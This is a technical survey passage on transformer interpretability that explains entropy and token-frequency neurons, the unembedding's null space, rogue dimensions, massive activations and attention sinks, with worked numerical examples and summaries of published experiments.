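Suppose w_up measures how strongly the stream predicts "review" and w_gate measures whether a verb should come next. If w_out also points towards "review", the neuron strengthens this prediction when a verb should come next, so it is a conditional enrichment neuron. If w_out points in the opposite direction, the neuron weakens the prediction under the same condition.

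In Llama 3.2 3B, 25 per cent of neurons write along one of the directions they read, and more than 80 per cent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Conditional enrichment neurons are most common in the early and middle layers, while depletion neurons appear mainly in the last few. Prediction neurons similarly tend to come before suppression neurons, but a depletion neuron is not necessarily a suppression neuron. It weakens the direction it reads, which need not correspond to any tokens, whereas a suppression neuron makes particular tokens less likely, whatever activates it. Gerstner and Schütze found a prediction or suppression neuron in OLMo-7B for each of the six read-write classes.

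The weights also do not determine whether a neuron strengthens or weakens a direction in a given text. The gate's activation function, SiLU, is slightly negative for negative inputs. If the gate's input is −1, SiLU gives −0.27, and multiplying by a linear branch value of 2 gives an activation of −0.54. An enrichment neuron then subtracts the direction it would normally add.

This small negative range matters when MLPs partly cancel what the previous layer has written, an effect that *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examined. In every gated model, most or all of this damping (71 to 140 per cent) came from neurons that would strengthen a direction with an open gate but had their gates closed. The share could exceed 100 per cent because the same kind of neuron offsets some of the damping when its gate is open. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which have no gates, the damping came from active neurons whose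 output weights oppose their input weights. This may help explain why opposed weights are common in the early layers of GPT-2 but not in those of gated models.

### What logit effects leave out

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives only its *direct* effect on the logits. A neuron in an early layer may matter mainly because later layers use its output, in which case its direct effect may be small or misleading. The scarcity of prediction neurons in the first half of the network therefore shows that few neurons there directly promote a narrow group of tokens, but neurons there may still help predict those tokens through later layers.

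The method also treats the final normalization as a fixed scaling factor. This approximation is reasonable for most neurons, because each one contributes little to the length of the residual stream vector, but it fails for neurons that act mainly by changing that length.

A neuron with high kurtosis may affect unrelated tokens. A neuron that raised 50 tokens for years and 50 for colours could have the same distribution as one that raised 100 tokens for years. The vocabulary channels of Avrahamy and colleagues, described earlier, could separate the two groups. The automated tests of Gurnee and colleagues can also reveal a mixture, but only if they include a test for each group.

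A neuron that affects one clear group of tokens may still not be monosemantic. A depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B suppresses forms of "again" when its activation is positive and promotes them when it is negative. Its strong positive activations often occur on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it may prevent the model from choosing the similar word "again". But the texts with its strongest negative activations have no obvious connection with "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that, because of superposition, unrelated features may push the residual stream away from the direction for "again", and that the neuron corrects this interference. If so, its activation tracks an error along one direction in the stream, and no single topic or type of text would describe when it is active.

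## Entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons

Suppression neurons lower the logits of particular tokens, while a few neurons in the last layers adjust the confidence of the model's predictions, whatever the predicted token. *Entropy neurons* do this by shrinking all the logits together, and *token-frequency neurons* do it by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is.

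### Large weights with almost no effect on the logits

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, built a tool that draws GPT-2's computation as a graph and labels each component with the token it promotes most. In these graphs, they noticed that some MLP neurons were active on almost every prompt. In each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium, at least one of the 4,096 neurons ranked among the 100 most active more than 85 per cent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output weight vectors, with a few extreme entries that contribute to the rogue dimensions of the residual stream, but they did not strongly promote any particular group of tokens. Katz and Belinkov guessed that they add a nearly constant vector to the stream, as a bias would, and called them "regularization neurons". They did not test this guess by changing the neurons' activations.

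Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons in a different way, by examining the neurons with the largest weights. They expected these to be important because weight decay penalizes large weights. Most of them responded only to the token that marks the beginning of a text. L23.945 (neuron 945 in the last layer), which had the 15th largest weights in one copy of GPT-2 medium, was an exception. Its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and no later layer could use the neuron's output, so it appeared to do almost nothing even though training had kept its weights large.

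### How an entropy neuron works

The explanation lies in the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream x has mean zero and is the sum of two orthogonal parts, r and z, where the unembedding W_U maps z to almost nothing. The logits are then

W_U x / s ≈ W_U r / s, with s = √((|r|² + |z|²) / d)

where d is the number of coordinates. The directions available to z form the *effective null space* of the unembedding. An entropy neuron writes almost entirely into this space. When it lengthens z, it leaves r unchanged but increases s, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

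For example, let the logits of three tokens be (4, 2, 0) when z is zero. If a neuron makes z √3 times as long as r, the length of the stream doubles, because √(1 + 3) = 2. This halves the logits to (2, 1, 0). The tokens keep their order, but the probability of the first falls from 0.87 to 0.67, and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to raising the *temperature*, a number that users can divide the logits by to make generated text more varied.

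They tested the idea by fixing the activation of L23.945 at a series of values. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, leaving out those with very large weights or very uniform logit effects. Raising the activation of L23.945 sharply increased s and the entropy of the prediction, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident.

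Another neuron, L22.2882, has output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Raising its activation reduced s and made the predictions more certain, so it is an *anti-entropy neuron*. It can shorten the stream only if z is nonzero. If r has length 4 and z has length 3, the stream has length 5. From there, an entropy neuron that lengthens z by 1 increases the stream's length to 5.66 and shrinks the logits by 12 per cent, while an anti-entropy neuron that shortens z by 1 reduces the stream's length to 4.47 and increases the logits by 12 per cent.

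If z pointed the other way, the two neurons would swap roles. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they raised the entropy neuron's activation, although they concluded only that the true mechanism may be more complicated. They also cautioned that fixing a neuron's activation at chosen values does not show that the model uses the neuron to regulate uncertainty on ordinary text.

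### Separating the effect of normalization

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested entropy neurons at their natural activations. They chose six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that had large weights and nearly uniform effects on the logits. They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the average absolute change in the loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. This is the neuron's *total effect*. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor s frozen at its original value, which gives the *direct effect*. The quantity

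1 − direct effect / total effect

measures how much of the neuron's influence passes through the normalization. If the ablation changes the loss by 0.010 nats on average, but only by 0.002 with s frozen, the result is 0.8.

The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Both effects are averages of absolute changes, so they show how a neuron acts on the output but not whether it improves the predictions.

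Many interpretability methods treat s as fixed, so they miss most of what these neurons do. This approximation can also be poor for other components. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small. The average error, measured against the exact effect, was 49 per cent of the average effect size.

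### The unembedding's effective null space

Stolfo and colleagues calculated the singular value decomposition of the unembedding to find the directions that it maps to nearly zero. The decomposition yields 768 orthogonal directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream, each with a *singular value*, the factor by which the unembedding stretches a vector along that direction. The singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. This is surprising because the model has only 768 dimensions in which to distinguish 50,257 tokens, yet it leaves about a dozen of them almost unused for this purpose.

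The fraction of a neuron's output that goes into these directions is

ρ = |V₀ w_out| / |w_out|

where V₀ projects a vector onto the null space. A random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125, if the null space has 12 dimensions. The six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively into the null space, so their ρ was close to 1. Across the whole layer, the neurons with the highest ρ were also those whose effects depended most on the normalization.

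None of this requires the residual stream to have a privileged basis, because rotating the stream and the unembedding together preserves the stream's length and the unembedding's singular values.

The reason a model would develop a null space is less clear. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which encourages the model to store information redundantly in the residual stream. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The singular values were generally lower with dropout, and the difference was larger for about the ten smallest. This supports a link between dropout and the null space in one pair of models. The idea that dropout also encourages entropy neurons remains a hypothesis.

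### Entropy neurons in other models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, treating the 1 per cent of singular directions with the smallest singular values as the null space. All these models had final-layer neurons that wrote mainly into this space. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating such neurons changed the entropy of the predictions but rarely changed which token was most likely.

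The normalization accounted for about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' total effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that variations in architecture and training settings may explain the difference.

Large weights led to the discovery of entropy neurons, but they are not a reliable sign of one either. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which studies what these neurons do when a text conflicts with facts stored in the model, found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B had smaller output weights than its other neurons. It therefore selected neurons only by their ρ and by how uniformly they affected the logits. The smaller weights may be because Llama has gated MLPs, in which rescaling can shrink a neuron's output weights without reducing its influence.

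### Hedging against confident mistakes

To see when an entropy neuron helps, Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. Whenever its activation exceeded the mean, they set it to the mean. This slightly lowered the loss on most tokens that the model predicted correctly, but raised it on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model incorrectly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

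In the earlier example, shrinking the logits from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0) raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first token is correct, and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third is. If the second token is never correct, the smaller logits give a lower average loss when the third is correct more than about 13 per cent of the time.

Language models contain *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mr. Smith", for instance, they raise the score of "Smith" when "Mr." appears again. This usually improves the prediction, but the next name may be different.

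Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a series of 100-token passages, each repeated twice in a row. During the second copy, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then capped these neurons' activations at their averages from the first copy. Capping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy on the second copy by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron's rise had been making the model less certain. Entropy increased slightly when they capped neurons 584 and 2123, which had therefore been making the model more certain.

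Long exact repetitions are unusual, so the researchers also used 1,000 natural texts in which a sequence of six tokens occurred twice. Neuron 2378 again had the largest effect, but it was smaller than before, with entropy falling by up to 20 per cent. Neuron 2870 also mattered, but it was strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when the model has the least evidence that the copying will continue.

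### What activates neuron 2378

Attention heads often attend to the first token when their usual function doesn't apply. Stolfo and colleagues therefore switched off induction heads by forcing all of each head's attention onto the first token. Switching off the strongest induction head, L5H1, lowered neuron 2378's activation during the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of two other induction heads alone had little effect, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. Switching off non-induction heads in the same layers had little effect.

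To test whether the neuron responds to the particular token an induction head copies, the researchers replaced the output of L5H1 with its average over the second copies. This removed the information about individual tokens but kept whatever was common to all repetitions. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, which suggests that it depends mostly on a general signal that repetition is occurring.

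The induction heads' signal does not seem sufficient on its own. Inserting the same average output during the first copy did not raise the neurons' activation much. The induction heads' direct contributions to most of the entropy neurons were also small, and often had the opposite sign to the observed change. Attention head L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contributed much more. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that these later components combine the induction heads' signal with evidence from other heads that the current token has occurred before, but they did not trace the full circuit.

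### Removing the normalization

If entropy neurons act through the normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues produced such models by replacing the varying divisor in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a constant. They did this one layer at a time, training the model a little further after each change so it could adapt. In GPT-2 medium, the final loss on web text was 2.76, compared with 2.74 for a model given the same amount of extra training with its normalization intact.

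The same three neurons in the last layer met the criteria for entropy neurons before and after LayerNorm was removed. Replacing any of them with its mean activation increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. A constant divisor makes some reduction in this effect inevitable, but its complete disappearance also means that the further training had not given these neurons another function. The neurons also became less important in the control model, which had the extra training but kept LayerNorm, so extra training alone can weaken them.

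Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 medium became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons would be expected to make the model more confident, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large for these neurons to be the only cause. Attention heads and other MLP neurons also received inputs whose size was no longer standardized.

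The small increase in loss means that GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without the entropy neurons' mechanism, at least after it has had a chance to adapt.

### Moving towards or away from common tokens

An entropy neuron can make a prediction less certain only by moving it towards a uniform distribution, in which a rare fragment of a name is as likely as "the". Without context, a better prediction is the *unigram distribution*, which gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training text. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that use this distribution.

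Let p_i be the frequency of token i in the training text. The *token-frequency direction* is a vector v with one entry per token in the vocabulary:

v_i = log p_i − (average of log p_k over all tokens k)

Common tokens have positive entries in v, and rare tokens have negative ones. Adding c times v to the logits multiplies each token's probability by p_i^c, and the softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all logits were initially equal, c = 1 would produce the unigram distribution, and c = 2 would make common tokens more likely than they are in that distribution.

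Stolfo and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia 410M, whose training text, the Pile, is public. They measured the distance between the unigram distribution p and the model's prediction q with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i), which is zero when the two are equal. Across 10,000 tokens, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the unigram distribution.

To find the neurons involved, they replaced each final-layer neuron's activation with its mean and then restored the logits' original component along v. If l and l′ are the logits before and after the ablation, the restored logits are

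l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / |v|²) v

This corresponds to freezing s in the test for entropy neurons. If the restoration undoes much of the ablation's effect on the loss, the neuron acted largely by changing the balance between common and rare tokens. Several neurons met this condition, and ablating them also changed the distance from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons did.

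The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small. The frequency direction accounted for about 60 per cent of the effect of the clearest ones. Token-frequency neurons may matter less in GPT-2 small, where they changed the distance from the unigram distribution much less than the entropy neurons did. In both models, some other neurons had a larger effect on the loss after the restoration than before. For these neurons, the change along the frequency direction partly cancelled their other effects.

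### A neuron that suppresses common tokens

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M is the example that Stolfo and colleagues studied most closely. Raising its activation moves the model's predictions towards the unigram distribution and makes them less certain. The neuron does so while suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies.

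A vocabulary of three tokens with frequencies of 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04 shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron subtracts half of v from the logits:

| Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.84 |

In the upper row, the prediction favours the common token too strongly, so suppressing that token moves the prediction closer to the unigram distribution and makes it less certain. In the lower row, the prediction favours the rare token, so suppressing the common token moves the prediction further from the unigram distribution and makes it more certain. In general, a small step against v reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence exactly when the average log token frequency is higher under the model's prediction than under the unigram distribution.

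The bias towards common tokens may come from a difference between datasets rather than an error in the model. Stolfo and colleagues took the token frequencies from the Pile, which includes computer code and scientific papers, but tested the model on C4, a collection of web pages. If everyday words are more frequent in C4, even a perfectly calibrated model would predict them more often than their frequency in the Pile suggests. Measuring the frequencies on C4 would show how much of the bias remains.

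The experiments with repeated passages fit the table's lower row. The average activation of neuron 417 increased during the second copy, and holding it at its earlier level raised the entropy of the predictions. Doing so also tended to raise the loss on tokens the model predicted well and lower it on tokens the model predicted badly. The neuron was therefore making the model more confident here, the opposite of its usual effect. This is probably because the model can confidently predict rare tokens when it is copying, and suppressing the common alternatives strengthens those predictions. "Suppresses common tokens" thus describes the neuron better than "lowers confidence", which is true only in some contexts.

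### What else determines a model's confidence

Training a model further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, often changes how confident it is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons cause this change. In each model, it selected the ten neurons with the most uniform effects on the logits from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. The neurons selected before and after the further training largely overlapped and had similar weight properties. The paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

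Comparing weights is not enough to support that conclusion, because changes in earlier layers could make an entropy neuron active more or less often even if its output weights stay the same. Ruling this out would require comparing the neurons' activations on the same texts, or transferring activations from one model to the other.

The probability a model assigns to its next token is only one kind of confidence. A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "80 per cent" when a user asks how sure it is of an answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that the findings on entropy and token-frequency neurons concern the calibration of output probabilities and do not explain how a model produces such a statement. The model might report the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, or it might use separate information about the answer's quality. Stolfo and colleagues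 use entropy and the distance from the unigram distribution as rough substitutes for confidence, and expect that models have other mechanisms for regulating it.

### Dense features in the residual stream

Sun and colleagues approached the same question through sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. They found that the density of *dense* features, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens, comes from the model's activations. Researchers had suspected that these features were artefacts of the autoencoder method. Sun and colleagues removed all the directions spanned by the dense features from the final-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B, and a new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, many dense ones still appeared.

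Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature activations in these autoencoders cannot be negative, so it takes two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Models may have pairs of entropy and anti-entropy neurons for a similar reason, because GELU allows large positive activations but only slightly negative ones.

Only 0.4 per cent of the final-layer features were closely aligned with the last ten singular directions of the unembedding. Three quarters of these were dense, and they made up 40 per cent of all dense features in that layer. They were active on texts with no obvious theme, and the tokens they promoted were mostly rare in the model's training data. However, the combined activation of one pair correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing the information along the pair's direction changed the entropy,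 but much less when the researchers froze the normalization's divisor.

This is evidence from another method that a model regulates its certainty through directions that the unembedding ignores. It does not establish that every direction in the null space has this function, since some of the null-space features hardly affected the entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features may help attention heads focus on the first token of a text. More than half of the dense features remain unexplained.

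### One concept or one action

Gurnee and colleagues describe entropy neurons as carrying out an action rather than representing a feature. The action is simple, and for most of the known entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, researchers understand it better than the input that triggers it.

Neuron 2378 might track a single property of the computation, such as whether the model is copying earlier text or risks being overconfident. The experiments on repeated passages cannot distinguish these possibilities, because copying and high confidence occur together there. One could compare the neuron's activation on equally confident predictions with and without repetition. If it were active only during repetition, "copying" would be the better description. The correlation with entropy that Sun and colleagues found has a related weakness, since these directions themselves influence the entropy. A better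 measure would be the model's entropy with their effect removed.

Even if each entropy neuron tracks one property, they do not all track the same one. Neuron 2870 responds to the beginning of a repetition and neuron 2378 to its continuation, while neurons 584 and 2123 make the model more certain. They all write to the same subspace of the residual stream, which has about a dozen dimensions in GPT-2 small. This subspace affects the size of the logits only through its total contribution to the length of the stream, so the model could divide that contribution among its neurons in many ways.

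Token-frequency neurons also have a recognizable effect, but it is more mixed. Even for the clearest ones in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, a substantial part of the effect does not go through the frequency direction. These neurons may combine a general adjustment for frequency with changes to particular tokens.

### Does constant usefulness explain these neurons?

Results from the toy models suggest that features relevant on most tokens, such as a transformer's uncertainty, should get their own neurons. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that the transformer keeps position in a consistent direction because position is always relevant.

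The argument is easiest to apply to a neuron's output. If neuron 2378 also promoted years, it would make years more likely every time it adjusted the model's confidence, whatever the text was about. It would also change the model's confidence in every context where a year should come next. An output confined to the null space avoids both problems.

But all language models need calibration, so this need cannot explain why the mechanism is much weaker in Pythia and Gemma than in GPT-2, LLaMA2 and Phi-2. It also doesn't explain why a model would use a few neurons with large weights instead of many neurons that each contribute a little to the length of the residual stream. A dense direction in the stream is compatible with either arrangement. Sun and colleagues also warn that dense features are active together so often that an autoencoder may find the right subspace without finding the directions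 the model uses within it.

Weight decay does not necessarily favour single neurons. As with the duplicate token neurons, splitting the work among several copies could lower the total penalty, especially when the output weights are as large as those of L23.945. Models may keep a direction for regulating certainty because it is always useful, but this work is probably concentrated in single neurons for other reasons, such as how the nonlinearity responds to signals that an adjustment is needed.

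## What rogue dimensions are and what they do

"Outlier" can refer to two different things in the residual stream. A *rogue dimension* is a coordinate whose values are far larger or more variable than those of other coordinates, usually across most tokens. A *massive activation* is a single huge value in one coordinate at a particular token, usually the first in the text.

The two are easy to confuse because some measures detect both. Suppose one coordinate has the value 20 at each of 1,000 tokens, and another has the value 2,000 at the first token and 0.5 at all the others. The first coordinate has the higher average, 20 against about 2.5, but the second has the higher maximum. Which coordinate looks exceptional therefore depends on whether a study ranks them by average or by maximum.

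### Large at most tokens or huge at a few

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied dense autoencoder features, set out the distinction most clearly in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In LLaMA2 7B, the largest value was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. A text typically had only four massive activations, in coordinates 1415 and 2533 at both the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2 13B, they occurred only at the first token, whatever that token was.

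The researchers then looked for coordinates that were large at many tokens and in many layers of the same two models. They found 10 in the smaller model and 25 in the larger one, and none of them had massive activations. Massive activations and uniformly large coordinates also occur separately in image models. In two of the three image models that Sun and colleagues examined, a few image patches had massive activations. The third had none, but one of its coordinates was uniformly large at every patch.

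The two phenomena also occur at different depths in the network. Massive activations appear suddenly in an early layer (the second in LLaMA2 7B), stay almost constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few. Coordinates that are large at most tokens are often most numerous in the last layer. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 such coordinates in the last layer of each of eight models, and no massive activations in that layer.

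Still, the two can be related. Earlier researchers had found an exceptionally large normalization weight in LLaMA2 13B at coordinate 2100, which is one of the model's two coordinates with massive activations. Counts of rogue dimensions depend heavily on the cutoff, so they are not comparable across studies.

### Disabling a few coordinates

The first detailed evidence that these coordinates matter came from BERT. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) looked for coordinates whose LayerNorm scale and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, two of the 768 coordinates met this condition, numbers 308 and 381.

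To disable a coordinate, the researchers set its scale and shift to zero in the output LayerNorm of every layer, which changes 24 weights out of more than 100 million. They measured the loss when the model had to fill in hidden words:

| Model | Intact | Worst coordinate disabled | All outlier coordinates disabled | Same number of random coordinates disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
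| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

The size of the weights alone does not explain the damage. Disabling the 24 largest scales in BERT-base and their shifts, wherever they were in the model, raised the loss only to 2.74. The two outlier coordinates differed in having large weights at the same position in layer after layer.

The symmetry argument applies to GPT-2 but not to BERT, which normalizes the residual stream itself after each addition. The effect was weaker in GPT-2. Disabling one coordinate in a large version raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once raised the perplexity more than 300-fold.

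Which coordinates become outliers appears arbitrary. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published copies of BERT-base had outliers at different positions with different signs. One would expect this if training tends to produce a few such coordinates but nothing in the architecture determines which ones.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, came across the phenomenon while trying to make large models use less memory. Their method stores numbers as integers between −127 and 127, scaled so that the largest value just fits, which means one huge coordinate can erase much of the information in the others. Raising the largest value from 3 to 60, for example, widens the gap between representable numbers from about 0.02 to about 0.47, so any value smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude is rounded to zero.

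LLM.int8() counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6 per cent of the positions. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of positions from 35 to 75 per cent. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates.

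The jump looks less sudden if the models are ordered by perplexity instead of size, because the outliers then spread smoothly as the models get better at predicting text. This suggests that the outliers depend on how well a model has learned its task, which is affected by the amount and quality of its training data as well as its size.

Setting at most seven outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for seven random coordinates. Zeroing the outliers also cut the average probability that attention heads gave to their most attended token from about 40 to 20 per cent. When Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier coordinates at higher precision and stored everything else in 8 bits, a model with 13 billion parameters kept its original perplexity of 12.45. The simplest 8-bit method, which stored the outliers in 8 bits too, raised it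 to 19.08.

These experiments show that later layers depend on the coordinates, but not that the coordinates carry information about the text. If a coordinate is close to 50 at every token, later layers adapt to that value during training. Setting it to zero then produces a vector unlike any that occurred in training, even if the coordinate carried no information. Replacing the coordinate with its mean would distinguish between the two possibilities, but both studies used zero.

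### How one coordinate distorts similarity

Researchers often compare two activation vectors u and v by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

so each coordinate contributes one term to the sum. Consider two vectors with 768 coordinates. In 767 of them, the values are unrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and in the last one both vectors have the value 50. The unrelated coordinates contribute about 0 to the sum and about 767 to each squared length. The shared one contributes 50² = 2,500 to both. The cosine is therefore about

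2,500 / (767 + 2,500) ≈ 0.77

although the vectors have nothing in common except one constant. Without that coordinate, it would be about 0.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this effect in four language models and called such coordinates rogue dimensions. They calculated the average cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens and each coordinate's share of it. In GPT-2's last layer, the average was 0.885, and a single coordinate accounted for 76 per cent of it. In one layer of XLNet, the average was 0.981, and one coordinate accounted for 99.6 per cent. The vectors of all tokens do lie in a narrow cone, as earlier researchers had concluded from such averages, but a few coordinates are enough to produce it.

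A coordinate that varies between tokens does more harm than a constant one, which raises all similarities without greatly changing which pairs are the most similar. Suppose the coordinate is 50 at some tokens and 10 at others, and everything else is unrelated as before. The cosine is then about 0.77 for two tokens with the value 50, 0.30 for a mixed pair and 0.12 for two tokens with the value 10. These differences come entirely from one coordinate, so they would mislead anyone who used the cosine to judge whether words had similar meanings.

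Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much this happens in practice by removing the most influential coordinates and checking how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. When they removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained only 23 per cent of the variance in the old ones. When they removed a single coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the figure was less than 3 per cent.

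A simple correction is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. With this change, similarities between word vectors agreed better with human judgements in nearly all layers of all four models. The last layers had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, but after the correction they did about as well as the middle ones.

Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation is a convenient correction because the exceptional directions lie so close to single axes. If we rotated the stream so that the large component lay at 45 degrees to two axes, every cosine would stay the same, but the correction would work less well because each of those two coordinates would mix the large component with something else.

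These coordinates did not have a comparably large effect on predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet to zero, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. Kovaleva and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues found that disabling coordinates damaged the models, but they disabled them throughout the network, where later layers could react to the change. Timkey and van Schijndel made their change after the last layer. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling the outliers in BERT's last layer alone did not disrupt the model.

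The rogue dimensions in this study also took unusual values at full stops and at the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, first tokens from different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions. So some of the coordinates that distort similarity are probably the ones with massive activations.

### Massive activations as fixed biases

Sun and colleagues did run the missing comparison between zero and the mean, for massive activations. They changed the values once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally:

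| Massive activations | Perplexity, LLaMA2 7B | Perplexity, LLaMA2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| set to zero | infinite | 5,729 |
| set to their means | 5.47 | 4.88 |

Perplexity here is measured on Wikipedia text. Changing at most four numbers can break the smaller model, but replacing them with constants does no measurable harm. The model depends on these values being present, but they don't have to vary with the text. They vary little anyway. The largest one in LLaMA2 7B averaged 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141.

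Normalization explains how a few numbers can have such an effect. Take a stream vector with 4,096 coordinates, two of which are 2,557 and −1,507. Even if the rest are small, its root mean square is about 46. Dividing by that turns the two large values into about 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.5 into about 0.01. At a token without massive activations, the root mean square might be 0.5, and the same value would become 1. Every later layer therefore receives almost the same input at the first token, whatever the word is, because normalization shrinks everything that distinguishes it from other words.

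A token that carries massive activations has nearly constant keys and values in the attention heads. Sun and colleagues found that attention in LLaMA2 7B was spread over many tokens before the massive activations appeared, and afterwards concentrated on the tokens that carried them. Xiao and colleagues had already described this concentration on the first token and called such tokens *attention sinks*.

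A sink is useful to a head because the head's attention weights must sum to 1. If a head copies names and the text contains none, it still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token is a good choice because it is the only one that every position can attend to. If its value vector is close to zero, attending to it switches the head off. If the value vector is constant but not zero, the head adds a fixed vector to the stream, like the bias in an MLP. Full stops and line breaks may also be suitable because they have little meaning of their own to lose.

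To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues gave every attention head an extra key k′ and value v′, which were learned during training and did not belong to any token. A head could then direct its attention to this pair instead of the first token. They trained three versions of GPT-2, which all performed equally well. The ordinary version and one with an additional token at the start of every text developed massive activations, but the version with the extra keys and values did not.

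This is stronger evidence than ablation, because it shows that massive activations don't develop when heads have another way to do the same thing. But the researchers tested this only on three small models.

The experiment also doesn't explain why the values lie in one or two coordinates. A large enough component along any fixed direction would dominate the normalization in the same way, even if that direction were spread over all 4,096 coordinates. The first token's function as an attention sink explains why its vector is large, but not why the vector aligns with the axes. That alignment probably comes from the optimizer.

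### Neurons that switch attention heads off

An attention head can turn off by attending to the first token. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 medium that help determine when a head does this, and called them attention-deactivation neurons.

When a neuron adds its output n w_out to the stream, the query of a head in a later layer changes by n W_Q w_out, ignoring normalization. The head's score for the first token then changes by

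n (W_Q w_out) · k_1

where k_1 is the first token's key. Because k_1 is nearly the same in every text, one can calculate this product from the weights and a single key, without searching for texts that activate the neuron. If the product is large and positive, an active neuron directs the head's attention to the first token.

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the first token and "President". If a neuron adds 2 to the score of the first token, that token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the weight of "President" falls to 0.12. The head then copies less than a quarter as much information about "President" as before. Neurons with a negative product have the reverse effect and make the head more active.

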